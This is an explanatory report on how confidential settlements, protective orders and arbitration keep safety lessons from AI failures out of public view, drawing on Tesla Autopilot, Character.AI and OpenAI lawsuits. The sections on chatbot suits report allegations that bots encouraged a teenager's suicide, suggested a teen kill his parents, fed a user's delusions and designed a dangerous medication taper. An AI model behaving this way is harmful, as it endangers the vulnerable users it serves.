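# Confidential Settlements and the Loss of Safety Lessons from AI Failures

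## How a lawsuit over an AI failure can end without a public account

A confidential settlement ends a legal claim and forbids the parties to disclose some or all of the terms, facts or evidence. *Keeping Settlements Secret* (Knutsen, 2010) cites estimates that about 96 percent of civil cases settle, and adds that the vast majority of those settlements keep something secret. People injured by AI systems sue in the same courts, under the same rules, as people injured by ladders or drugs, so there is little reason to expect their cases to end differently.

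When a lawsuit ends without a public account, safety learning may be lost. This learning has four steps: someone notices a failure, someone finds its cause, the maker corrects the fault, and the lesson spreads to others who could make the same mistake. Some people want courts to release whatever hazards a lawsuit uncovers. Others defend confidentiality because they think it makes settlement possible, and a third group would leave the learning to reporting and investigation bodies like those in aviation. To judge between these views, one has to know what the ordinary rules keep secret, from whom, and when.

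Most of the evidence comes from the United States. American courts make companies hand over far more internal material than courts in most other countries do, so there is more to learn from a lawsuit and more that can be kept from the public. Federal court dockets are online, so researchers can compile statistics from them. Many of the largest AI developers also have their headquarters in the United States.

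### From the complaint to the protective order

Suppose a fictional company called Calder sells an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. Ruth Doyle asks it about her blood thinner. The assistant mixes up two drugs with similar names and tells her to take double the right dose, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. The mistake comes from a step in Calder's software that shortens long drug records before the model reads them. Two earlier users have complained of the same error, and at least one rival shortens its records in the same way.

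Doyle's lawyer files a complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit and sets out her allegations. Anyone can read it. It names both sides and describes the wrong dose and the bleeding. But her lawyer writes it before seeing any of Calder's records, so it doesn't mention the shortening step or the two earlier users. Readers can learn from a complaint that a failure was alleged, but usually not what caused it. Complaints do tend to stay public, even when settlements are sealed. Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues (2004), in *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, found 1,270 apparently sealed settlements among 288,846 federal cases, and the complaint was open in 97 percent of them. If Calder pays after a letter from Doyle's lawyer, before she files anything, there is no docket for an outsider to find.

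Doyle may be unable to take her case to court if she accepted Calder's terms of service. Such terms often contain an arbitration clause, a promise to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. Courts enforce most of these clauses under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, and Calder would probably ask the judge to do so soon after receiving the complaint. An arbitrator holds hearings in private and usually sends the decision only to the parties. The papers go on no public docket, so the rules about access to court records do not apply to them. Doyle may still talk about her case unless the clause, the arbitration provider's rules or a later settlement forbids it. California requires arbitration firms to publish a few facts about consumer cases, such as the company's name, the type of dispute and the outcome. People can use these facts to count claims but can learn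 little from them about what went wrong. A person who never accepted the terms, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, can normally still sue in court.

If the case stays in court, it moves to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, data and testimony. The cause comes out at this stage, as Doyle's lawyer gets the error reports, the engineers' messages and the test results, and questions the engineers under oath. Lawyers once filed all this with the court, which made it part of the public record. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide for judges from the federal courts' research agency, explains that the parties now keep this material themselves, largely because courts ran short of storage. Outsiders have no right to demand it, but Doyle is free to share what she receives with a reporter, a regulator or another victim's lawyer, unless a judge forbids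 it.

A judge can forbid disclosure with a protective order. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows one for "good cause", to protect a party from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". The rule also covers trade secrets and other commercial information. To show good cause, according to Reagan's guide, the company must show specifically that disclosure would cause it a clearly defined and serious injury. A business that claims embarrassment must show significant harm to its competitive and financial position.

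Calder will rarely have to argue for secrecy document by document. In a case with many documents, judges commonly issue a blanket order, under which the company stamps pages "confidential" as it hands them over and the stamp holds until someone challenges it. Often both sides ask for the order jointly, which makes it a stipulated protective order. Doyle's lawyer might agree to one, since the lawyer owes a duty to Doyle and not to Calder's other users. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) explains that plaintiffs' lawyers want the documents quickly and expect a company without an order to fight over each one. The American Association for Justice, the plaintiffs' lawyers' organization, says manufacturers commonly answer the first request for documents by declaring that they can produce nothing until a protective order is on file.

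Federal appeals courts disagree about how closely a trial judge must review a joint request for secrecy. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits require the judge to find good cause independently. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits accept the parties' agreement and leave the question of good cause until someone contests the secrecy. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many AI developers have their headquarters.

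Doyle would probably sign an order based on the *Model Stipulated Protective Order* (2022), a template from the Northern District of California, the federal court for San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The template lets her use Calder's confidential material only for this lawsuit and show it only to listed people, such as lawyers, experts, witnesses and court staff. Most of them must first sign an undertaking that exposes them to punishment for contempt of court. The list does not include regulators, journalists or lawyers in other cases. If a court in another case orders her to produce the material, she must warn Calder, which can then ask that court to block her. Her duties continue after the lawsuit ends, and within 60 days she must return or destroy all the material and certify in writing that she has kept no copies. Her lawyers may keep an archive of filings, testimony and expert reports,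 which remains subject to the order.

The template also limits confidentiality. It prohibits stamping documents confidential en masse, lets anyone in the case challenge a stamp at any time, and requires the company to justify the stamp if challenged. It doesn't cover what Doyle already knew, so she can still show a reporter the screenshot with the wrong dose on it.

The order most directly affects other victims. As the American Association for Justice complains, blanket orders keep lawyers suing the same company from comparing what they received and noticing that the company has withheld something. Another victim can ask the judge to loosen the order, and the judge will weigh that request against Calder's reliance on the order. A request made after the lawsuit settles may come too late. Reagan recounts a case in which a journalist sought files of complaints against police officers. The trial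 judge agreed to lift the order, but the appeals court reversed because the lawsuit had settled and the journalist had no standing in a closed case.

A regulator can often demand documents from the company itself, but it has to know that there is something to ask for. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gave this reason for rejecting the argument that regulators are better placed when it consulted on secrecy in car lawsuits. NHTSA (2016) added that manufacturers do not always report what they should, or report it on time.

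### Motions, settlement and dismissal

After discovery, Calder may file a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. Doyle's lawyer responds and attaches the best evidence, including the two earlier complaints. Documents that a party files to influence a judge's decision become judicial records, which the public has a presumptive right to read. That right comes from common law older than the federal rules and, in the view of many courts, also from the First Amendment.

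Calder needs a sealing order to hide such a document. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, summarize the test. In most circuits the company must show compelling reasons, a much higher standard than good cause. The judge must review the papers document by document, give specific reasons on the record, and hide no more than necessary, even when nobody objects, because the people harmed by the secrecy are not before the court. Courts accept trade secrets, medical records and children's privacy as grounds, but not mere damage to reputation. Calder could perhaps seal the engineering details of its shortening step, but it should have trouble sealing the fact that two users had complained. An outsider can later ask the court to unseal a document, and whoever wants it kept sealed must still justify the secrecy.

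The strict test does not cover every document. The Eleventh Circuit uses a standard close to good cause for certain documents, and many courts are lenient about papers attached to discovery disputes. The federal rules offer little guidance on procedure, so courts rely on local rules. An examination of more than seven hundred of these rules across all ninety-four federal districts, excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), found "alarming inconsistencies". Whether trial judges apply the test faithfully is a separate question.

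A trial would make nearly all the evidence public, since witnesses testify in open court. Calder therefore has the most to gain from settling just before trial. Knutsen points out that a defendant who prizes secrecy may not want to risk even a summary judgment motion, because it would make the facts public. By the eve of trial, the engineers have testified in depositions and the experts have written their reports. The two sides know as much about the failure as they ever will, while outsiders may still have only the complaint.

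A company facing a dozen claims also has a reason to settle the strongest first, meaning those with the most damaging documents, and take the weak ones to trial. The public verdicts would then come from the weak claims and make the product look safer than the documents in the settled cases suggest. This argument rests on incentives, and strong claims may instead settle early because both sides can see what they are worth. Still, it is a reason to be careful about treating a run of defense wins as evidence that the product is safe.

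The settlement itself is a contract, and no judge applies any test to it. The parties sign it, keep it in their lawyers' files, and send the court a short notice that the case is over. The confidentiality clause can reach further than either kind of court order, because it can cover what Doyle knew before she sued. In car cases, NHTSA observed, settlements often require the parties not to discuss the underlying facts or allegations. Knutsen lists the exceptions that a clause may contain, for talking to close family, lawyers, accountants, therapists or the government, and the penalties, such as a fixed sum for each breach or cancellation of the whole deal, though in 2010 neither appeared to be common in standard agreements. If Doyle talks, Calder can sue her for breach of contract, but she does not face contempt unless a judge has made the agreement part of a court order. A judge might refuse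 to enforce a clause that endangers the public, but Doyle could find out only by breaking her promise and perhaps risking the money.

| Stage | The public and rival developers | The regulator | Other victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Doyle's allegations | The same, if someone there reads the docket | The same, and the name of a lawyer to call |
| Discovery under a protective order | Nothing | Nothing from Doyle; it may have powers to ask Calder | Nothing, unless a judge loosens the order |
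| Motions | The papers, minus whatever the judge seals | The same | The same |
| Settlement and dismissal | The fact that the case ended | The same, plus whatever the clause lets Doyle report | The same, and Doyle may no longer talk to them |

### Settlements that stay in public view

A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, cannot be settled entirely in private. The judge must independently decide whether the settlement is fair to the absent members, who receive notice of its terms. If Calder's customers sued together for a refund, the agreement would normally be on the docket. But many arbitration clauses forbid class actions, and serious injuries differ so much between victims that lawyers often file a separate suit for each one.

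Consent orders with government agencies are usually public too. When the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, settles with a company, it publishes its allegations and the proposed order and invites comment. The company typically admits nothing, and the agency's investigative file stays closed. *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements* (Reagan, 2006) describes a 2003 compilation of court rules in which ten states had provisions aimed at keeping settlements with public bodies unsealed.

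If Doyle had been fifteen, her parents would have needed a judge's approval in most states to settle her claim permanently. The judge would ask whether the sum was fair to her and whether her lawyer was taking too much of it. The review would not ordinarily cover whether the assistant was still giving other people double doses. Federal filings identify a child only by initials, and a judge may seal the amount. The approval process therefore leaves a public record that a settlement took place, but it may add nothing about the failure.

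### Which secrets break which step

Doyle's case could end with four separate things hidden from the public: how much Calder paid, who Doyle is, what went wrong, and what Calder's internal documents contain. Some of these matter far more than others for learning about safety.

The settlement amount matters least. Other victims may take a large payment as a sign that their own claims are worth bringing, which helps a little with notice, and a publicly known amount may push a company toward correction. But no one can learn anything about the dose from the figure. Reagan found that when federal courts sealed a settlement agreement, the amount was typically the only part of the court record that the sealing kept secret, and he saw this as a correction to more lurid accounts. His example is a woman whose pharmacy, a branch of CVS, gave her a powerful antipsychotic instead of a hormone drug. Her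 settlement was secret, but the public knew her name, the pharmacy, the alleged error and the injury. Only the payment and what her lawyer had learned in discovery stayed hidden. The discovery material is an important omission, because Reagan himself allows that the error might have been one pharmacist's slip, a bad procedure at that branch or a fault across the company, and discovery is where one would look to find out which.

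Hiding the victim's identity usually does little harm if the facts of the case are public, but it can hamper an investigator who needs the victim's medical records or wants to know whether two reports describe the same event.

Secrecy about the facts keeps people from noticing a failure and keeps its lessons from spreading. If Doyle settles before filing and promises silence, the next patient's doctor and the regulator have no way to know that that patient's overdose is the second of its kind. Secrecy about the documents keeps everyone except Calder and the people under the protective order from learning the cause. Even full disclosure would not always reveal the cause, because Doyle's lawyer only has to prove that Calder is liable. The two ignored complaints may be enough for that, and discovery can end before anyone has worked out exactly why the software confused the drugs.

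Secrecy affects correction less directly than it affects the other steps. Calder can read its own files, find the shortening step and fix it even if Doyle is under a gag. But the gag prevents outsiders from checking the repair and reduces their pressure on the company to make one. The rival that shortens its records in the same way learns nothing from the case. If one of the rival's users takes a double dose and sues, a new lawyer will have to begin discovery from the start.

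## What settled AI cases have and have not revealed

Tesla has settled some lawsuits over its driver-assistance software and fought others in front of a jury, so readers can compare what outsiders learned from each. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more advanced version. Both need a driver ready to take over, and after a crash Tesla usually argues that the driver was at fault. Between April 2024 and September 2026, it settled at least seven suits over crashes involving these systems. Juries have decided three others since 2023.

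### Seven Tesla settlements

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X, with Autopilot on, left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and sped up into a concrete barrier. His family sued the next year, claiming that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, leading owners to stop watching the road. Tesla settled, according to court papers from April 8, 2024, the day before the trial was to begin, the Associated Press reported in *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). The papers did not include the amount.

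The public already knew a fair amount about this crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, had published a report on it in 2020, and there was evidence that Huang had been playing a video game on his phone. One piece of discovery also became public in early 2023, a deposition in which a Tesla engineer testified that the company had staged a 2016 promotional video of a car driving itself. But no jury weighed the family's main claim, that Tesla's marketing had made Huang inattentive.

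Jeremy Banner died in Florida in 2019 when his Tesla Model 3 drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault* (Nayak, 2023) listed his family's suit among five pending cases over deaths linked to Autopilot and gave 2024 as the likely year of trial. The family settled in 2025. At least three of those five cases have now settled, and one has produced a verdict.

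Tesla settled two more cases in September 2025, a few weeks after it lost that one case. In the first, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit Benjamin Maldonado's car in 2019, killing his 15-year-old son Jovani. The family settled about a month before trial, according to Claims Journal. In the other, a Model S on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, near Los Angeles, and killed two people in a Honda Civic. That trial was also due in October, as Reuters reported in *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025). Neither notice disclosed the terms, stating only that dismissal depended on "satisfactory completion of specified terms."

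The Gardena plaintiffs settled only with Tesla and planned to take the driver and some other defendants to trial. Such a trial can still bring out the facts of the crash. But plaintiffs who have settled with the manufacturer gain nothing by proving that its software failed, and doing so may hurt them, because any blame the jury assigns to Tesla could reduce what the driver owes them.

James Tran's case looked weaker. His Model Y hit a police vehicle blocking a Texas freeway in November 2020, and he claimed that Autopilot could not detect emergency vehicles with flashing lights. Tesla replied that he had been drinking at a casino and had dozed off at the wheel, and that he had no expert to show that Autopilot was to blame. The judge let the case go ahead. Tesla filed a notice of settlement on November 6, 2025, five days before the trial date, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles another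 lawsuit over Autopilot crash, 4th since losing first trial*. A company that has just lost $243 million may settle even a case it would probably win rather than risk a jury trial, so Tran's settlement is poor evidence that Autopilot failed. It also doesn't quite fit the idea that companies settle the damaging cases and try the weak ones.

In 2023, 71-year-old Johna Story got out of her car on an Arizona highway to wave traffic around a crash that sun glare had caused. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving (FSD) struck and killed her. Her daughter settled with Tesla in mid-2026 on undisclosed terms, as The Next Web reported in *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*. Story's death had helped to prompt a federal investigation into how FSD performs in glare. That investigation stayed open, so it could still find the cause despite the settlement.

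The latest settlement, in September 2026, concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles an hour with Autopilot on. His brother Caleb survived with serious injuries. This case had already added a pretrial ruling to the record. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed facts but kept the claim that it had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, calling the name "plausibly misleading." At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal claim. The ruling was therefore a more modest step than Electrek suggests in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, which treats it as the crux of the case against Tesla. Nobody has found that the name actually misled Mendoza, and the settlement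 ends this lawsuit without deciding the question.

| Case | Settlement | Distance from trial | What became public | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | April 2024 | One day | Federal crash report; testimony about the staged video | Amount; a test of the claim about marketing |
| Banner | 2025 | Unclear; trial once likely in 2024 | How the crash happened | Terms; a tested account of why the car did not stop for the trailer |
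| Maldonado | September 2025 | About a month | How the crash happened | Terms; why the car did not slow for traffic |
| Gardena | September 2025 | About a month | How the crash happened | Terms; Tesla's evidence on the red light |
| Tran | November 2025 | Five days | Both sides' main arguments | Terms; whether the software detected the police vehicle |
| Story | Mid-2026 | Unclear | How the crash happened; a federal investigation | Terms; what Tesla's files show about glare |
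| Mendoza | September 2026 | Unclear | The ruling on the Autopilot name | Terms; internal evidence on Tesla's claims for Autopilot |

In the cases that settled within a month of trial, the lawyers must have finished most of their discovery, so evidence on the questions in the last column probably exists. Most of it has not been filed with the court and so does not need to be sealed, although Electrek says that Tesla pays to keep such evidence sealed. The settlements are also not legally an admission, as Electrek calls them.

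### The case that went to trial

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee but turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui in the *Washington Post*, reports that they said they had passed up "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had behaved after the crash. Tesla rejected a proposal to settle for $60 million, according to Reuters. The case went to a public trial because both sides, unusually, refused to settle.

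Some of the evidence became public before the trial began. Judge Beth Bloom's 70-page opinion explaining why the case should go to a jury covers the 2016 video and several of Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

The most important evidence was a file Tesla calls a collision snapshot, a record of what the car's cameras detected just before the impact. According to the court records that Thadani and Siddiqui describe, the car sent this file to Tesla's servers right after the crash, and Tesla's system confirmed that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy as well. About two months later, a highway patrol investigator took the car's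 computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The plaintiffs spent years asking for the snapshot, and Tesla said it did not have it.

In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers from the highway patrol and hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, with long experience recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, and an expert witness for the plaintiffs explained that starting the computer can trigger software updates and endanger the stored data. The two sides eventually agreed on terms, and the hacker worked from a forensic copy. Within minutes he found the data and confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash.

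Tesla failed to produce the file but denies hiding anything. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" and blamed a "ridiculous perfect storm." He told the jury that Tesla had no reason to hide the file, because it showed that McGee had time to react. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," he said. Tesla also told the court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the manager's testimony about a deletion. Judge Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. The plaintiffs' lawyers still believe Tesla withheld it deliberately.

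The jurors watched a video that the hacker had made from the data. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, yet still planning a path straight through the parked truck. The public never got this kind of detail from the settled cases. It lets an engineer rule out the possibility that the cameras missed the obstacle and look at what the software did next. Without it, outsiders would know only that a Tesla on Autopilot failed to stop, and would have to guess whether the cameras were at fault. However, a car at 60 miles an hour covers 170 feet in about two seconds, so the software may have detected the truck too late to help much. Tesla also argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

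On August 1, 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. It assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. A finding of legal cause is stronger than an allegation because both sides had a chance to challenge the evidence, but it does not identify the software that failed or explain how to fix it.

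The trial tested the plaintiffs' accusations as well as Tesla's defense. The judge refused to exclude evidence of other Autopilot crashes, which Tesla argued were too different. She also criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking Musk's statements out of context, calling their use of them "misleading" and "manipulative." When a case settles, claims like those remain in the complaint, untested. A settlement can leave a company under suspicion for something it did not do, or leave a real fault unexplained.

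Electrek points out that lawyers in the dozens of other cases against Tesla can now use what came out in Miami. They also know where to look for a collision snapshot and why nobody should switch on the computer first. But according to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla says it has produced similar data in other lawsuits, and greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a crash that happened today. The Miami plaintiffs had also been preparing to go to trial without the snapshot, and if the highway patrol had thrown the computers away, even a fully public trial would have revealed much less.

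Judge Bloom refused to set aside the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, as Horvitz & Levy noted in *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026), and the company appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, since the jury mostly blamed the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, Electrek reported. That cap would be a little under $130 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief supporting Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August 2026 on its page for *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The testimony would remain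 public even if a reversal spared Tesla the money.

The public can also learn from a trial that the company wins. Tesla won both of the Autopilot cases that went to juries in 2023, as Nayak reported. In the first, a Los Angeles jury rejected a woman's claim that Autopilot had steered her Model S into a median. The second, in Riverside, California, concerned Micah Lee, who died when his Model 3 left a freeway and hit a tree. The lawyer for the crash's two survivors showed the jury internal records of a 2017 safety analysis and said they identified a defect that could make a Tesla swerve out of its lane. Tesla's lawyer called the claim "hot air" and said only a person in the car could have turned the wheel so far. The company also contended that Lee had been drinking and that nothing proved Autopilot was on. The jurors may have sided with Tesla only because they doubted that Autopilot was on,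 so the verdict doesn't settle what the 2017 analysis meant. But because of the trial, other engineers and lawyers now know the analysis exists.

### Character.AI and Google

In chatbot cases, unlike in car crashes, the victim's family often already has the main evidence. The conversation is on the user's phone or account, and the family can quote it in the complaint.

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to its bots, that the service responded poorly when he wrote about harming himself, and that a bot had encouraged him to "come home" to it moments before his death. Other families also sued, and one complaint alleged that a bot told a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable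 response to limits on screen time. Parents and rival companies learned from these complaints that long, intimate conversations between chatbots and teenagers could go badly wrong. The lawsuits never established how far the conversations caused the deaths and injuries.

Before the Garcia case ended, the court ruled that the chatbot may count as a product under product liability law, according to a George Mason University review of the case (2026). The ruling helps later plaintiffs because it lets them argue that a chatbot has a defective design, though the judge did not find that this chatbot had one.

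On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The parties called the agreement a settlement in principle. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, counted four more settled cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan, in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), found that the filings contained no admission of liability and no details of the deal. The terms were still not public by early December 2026.

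The biggest product change came before the settlement. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots, and it introduced a system for checking ages. The company was then facing more and more lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, so it is hard to say how much Garcia's complaint contributed to the change. Still, the company made the change without a verdict or public disclosure of its internal documents. The families' lawyers worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a bot they depended on. They also had doubts about how the company would carry out the policy, which a trial might have given outsiders a way to check.

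The discovery that never became public could also have shown whether Character.AI tested its bots on conversations like Setzer's before it opened them to teenagers, how often its systems noticed a user writing about suicide, and what happened next. Google's files might be even more useful. The families' lawyers claimed that the founders had built the underlying technology at Google and left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had developed. If Google's reasons concerned safety, every company that makes companion bots would benefit from reading them. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasted the settlement with the choice of social media companies, which were then weeks away from a trial over similar harms to children.

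Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which puts its records in doubt, though Google still has its own files. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. In its auction announcement, Character.AI said that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This exception protects children's privacy, but it also covers the conversations an investigator would most want to study, and they will be lost if the old company deletes them. A company must normally keep evidence for lawsuits it faces or expects, but that duty may lapse for claims it has already settled.

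Bankruptcy might also reveal a little about a settlement. A bankrupt company has to list its creditors, its recent lawsuits and many of the payments it made in the 90 days before filing, and these papers are usually public. If Character.AI filed for bankruptcy while it still owed the families money, or shortly after paying them, the sum could appear there, though nobody would learn much about safety from it.

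### The open suits against OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have not ended, so they show how much a case can reveal before anyone settles. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious his conversations were but had not cut them off (Fortune, 2025). They also alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocked content and how easily users could reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a safety lesson that other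 developers could use to test their own systems.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer that November, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both accounts could be partly right. Judging them would require the full conversations and OpenAI's records of what its systems flagged.

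Most of the California cases are now coordinated in one proceeding. The San Francisco Superior Court joined twelve suits on February 3 in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father and a bank suing in another case opposed it. The judge paused all the cases and barred discovery motions until a new judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

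Coordinating the cases may slow the oldest ones, but it should help the plaintiffs' lawyers notice patterns. Lawyers for the first eight cases told the San Francisco Superior Court in a memorandum that they expected terabytes of data from OpenAI, and that the cases involved the same version of the same product. If one family settles, the other families' lawyers will still have the shared documents, but the public will not. By early December 2026, no jury had heard any of these cases and no settlement was publicly known.

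Other suits are proceeding. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That month a California judge told OpenAI to hand over the chats of a man whose former girlfriend says that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She needed a court to get them because they were not on her own phone. A newer complaint resembles Ruth Doyle's fictional one. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors and other developers can act on that warning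 now, although nobody has yet proved the allegation or explained why the model would give such advice.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and on October 14 eight more states filed suits in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They rely partly on material already public, such as whistleblowers' statements and OpenAI's admissions about an incident with its autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

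An attorney general has powers to demand documents that Doyle and the Raines lack, and does not need the settlement money to pay hospital bills. If one of the nine states settles, the terms will probably be public but OpenAI's documents may not be, as with other government settlements.

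## The case for disclosure: secrecy lets known hazards go on causing harm

A confidential settlement can benefit everyone who signs it. The company avoids publicity and perhaps further claims, and the injured person gets money sooner and perhaps more of it. But people who later use the same product have no say in the agreement, and some of them may be injured because the hazard stayed secret. This argument for disclosure holds even if no one in the lawsuit behaved badly.

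In *The Case Against Secret Settlements*, Richard Zitrin (1999), a San Francisco lawyer who taught legal ethics, blamed the rules of his own profession, which generally require lawyers to put their clients' interests ahead of society's. If Calder, the fictional maker of the medicine assistant, offers Ruth Doyle extra money for her silence and she wants it, her lawyer has to help her get it. Zitrin proposed a rule that would forbid lawyers on either side to take part in an agreement that keeps information from the public if they reasonably believe the information directly concerns a substantial danger to health or safety. The amount of the settlement could stay secret. Without a new ethics rule, he wrote, "innocent people will suffer." He thought the state laws against secrecy were too weak by themselves because they depend on judges who want cases to settle.

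In their study of sealing orders, Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that "there is no constituency for transparency" in the courtroom. Defendants want to hide any sign of wrongdoing, plaintiffs usually go along, judges have crowded calendars, and outsiders who could intervene rarely do. Reuters examined 55 large product cases with sealed health or safety information and found that plaintiffs' lawyers had filed it under seal in nearly all of them (Claims Journal, 2019). Dozens of these lawyers told Reuters that they felt compelled to accept secrecy because badly injured clients with mounting bills could not wait for a fight over documents.

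### The price of silence

The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modeled who gains from such a bargain in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (2002). Their model has one defendant and two injured people, neither of whom at first connects the injury with the defendant. One finds out and sues. The more publicity her case gets, the more likely the other is to realize that he has a claim too. A trial brings the most publicity and a confidential settlement the least. The outcome of her case also helps him judge how strong his own claim is, since the defendant is equally culpable in both cases. The early plaintiff can therefore charge the defendant for keeping quiet.

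Suppose another patient has a claim against Calder worth $300,000. He has a 60 percent chance of discovering it if Doyle speaks and a 20 percent chance if she doesn't. Her silence then saves Calder $120,000 on average, and she can demand part of that on top of her damages. She is unlikely to get all of it, because she doesn't know exactly how much Calder stands to lose from a trial. So she gains less than the other patient loses. The model's general result is that confidentiality makes the early plaintiff and the defendant better off, and the later plaintiff and the average plaintiff worse off. Confidentiality does reduce the parties' total spending on trials.

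Daughety and Reinganum give the example of 178 residents of two North Carolina trailer parks who sued the oil company Conoco, accusing it of letting gasoline leak into their drinking water. Conoco settled partway through the trial, and the court sealed the settlement. At the time, the company was defending itself against more than fifty similar claims around the country.

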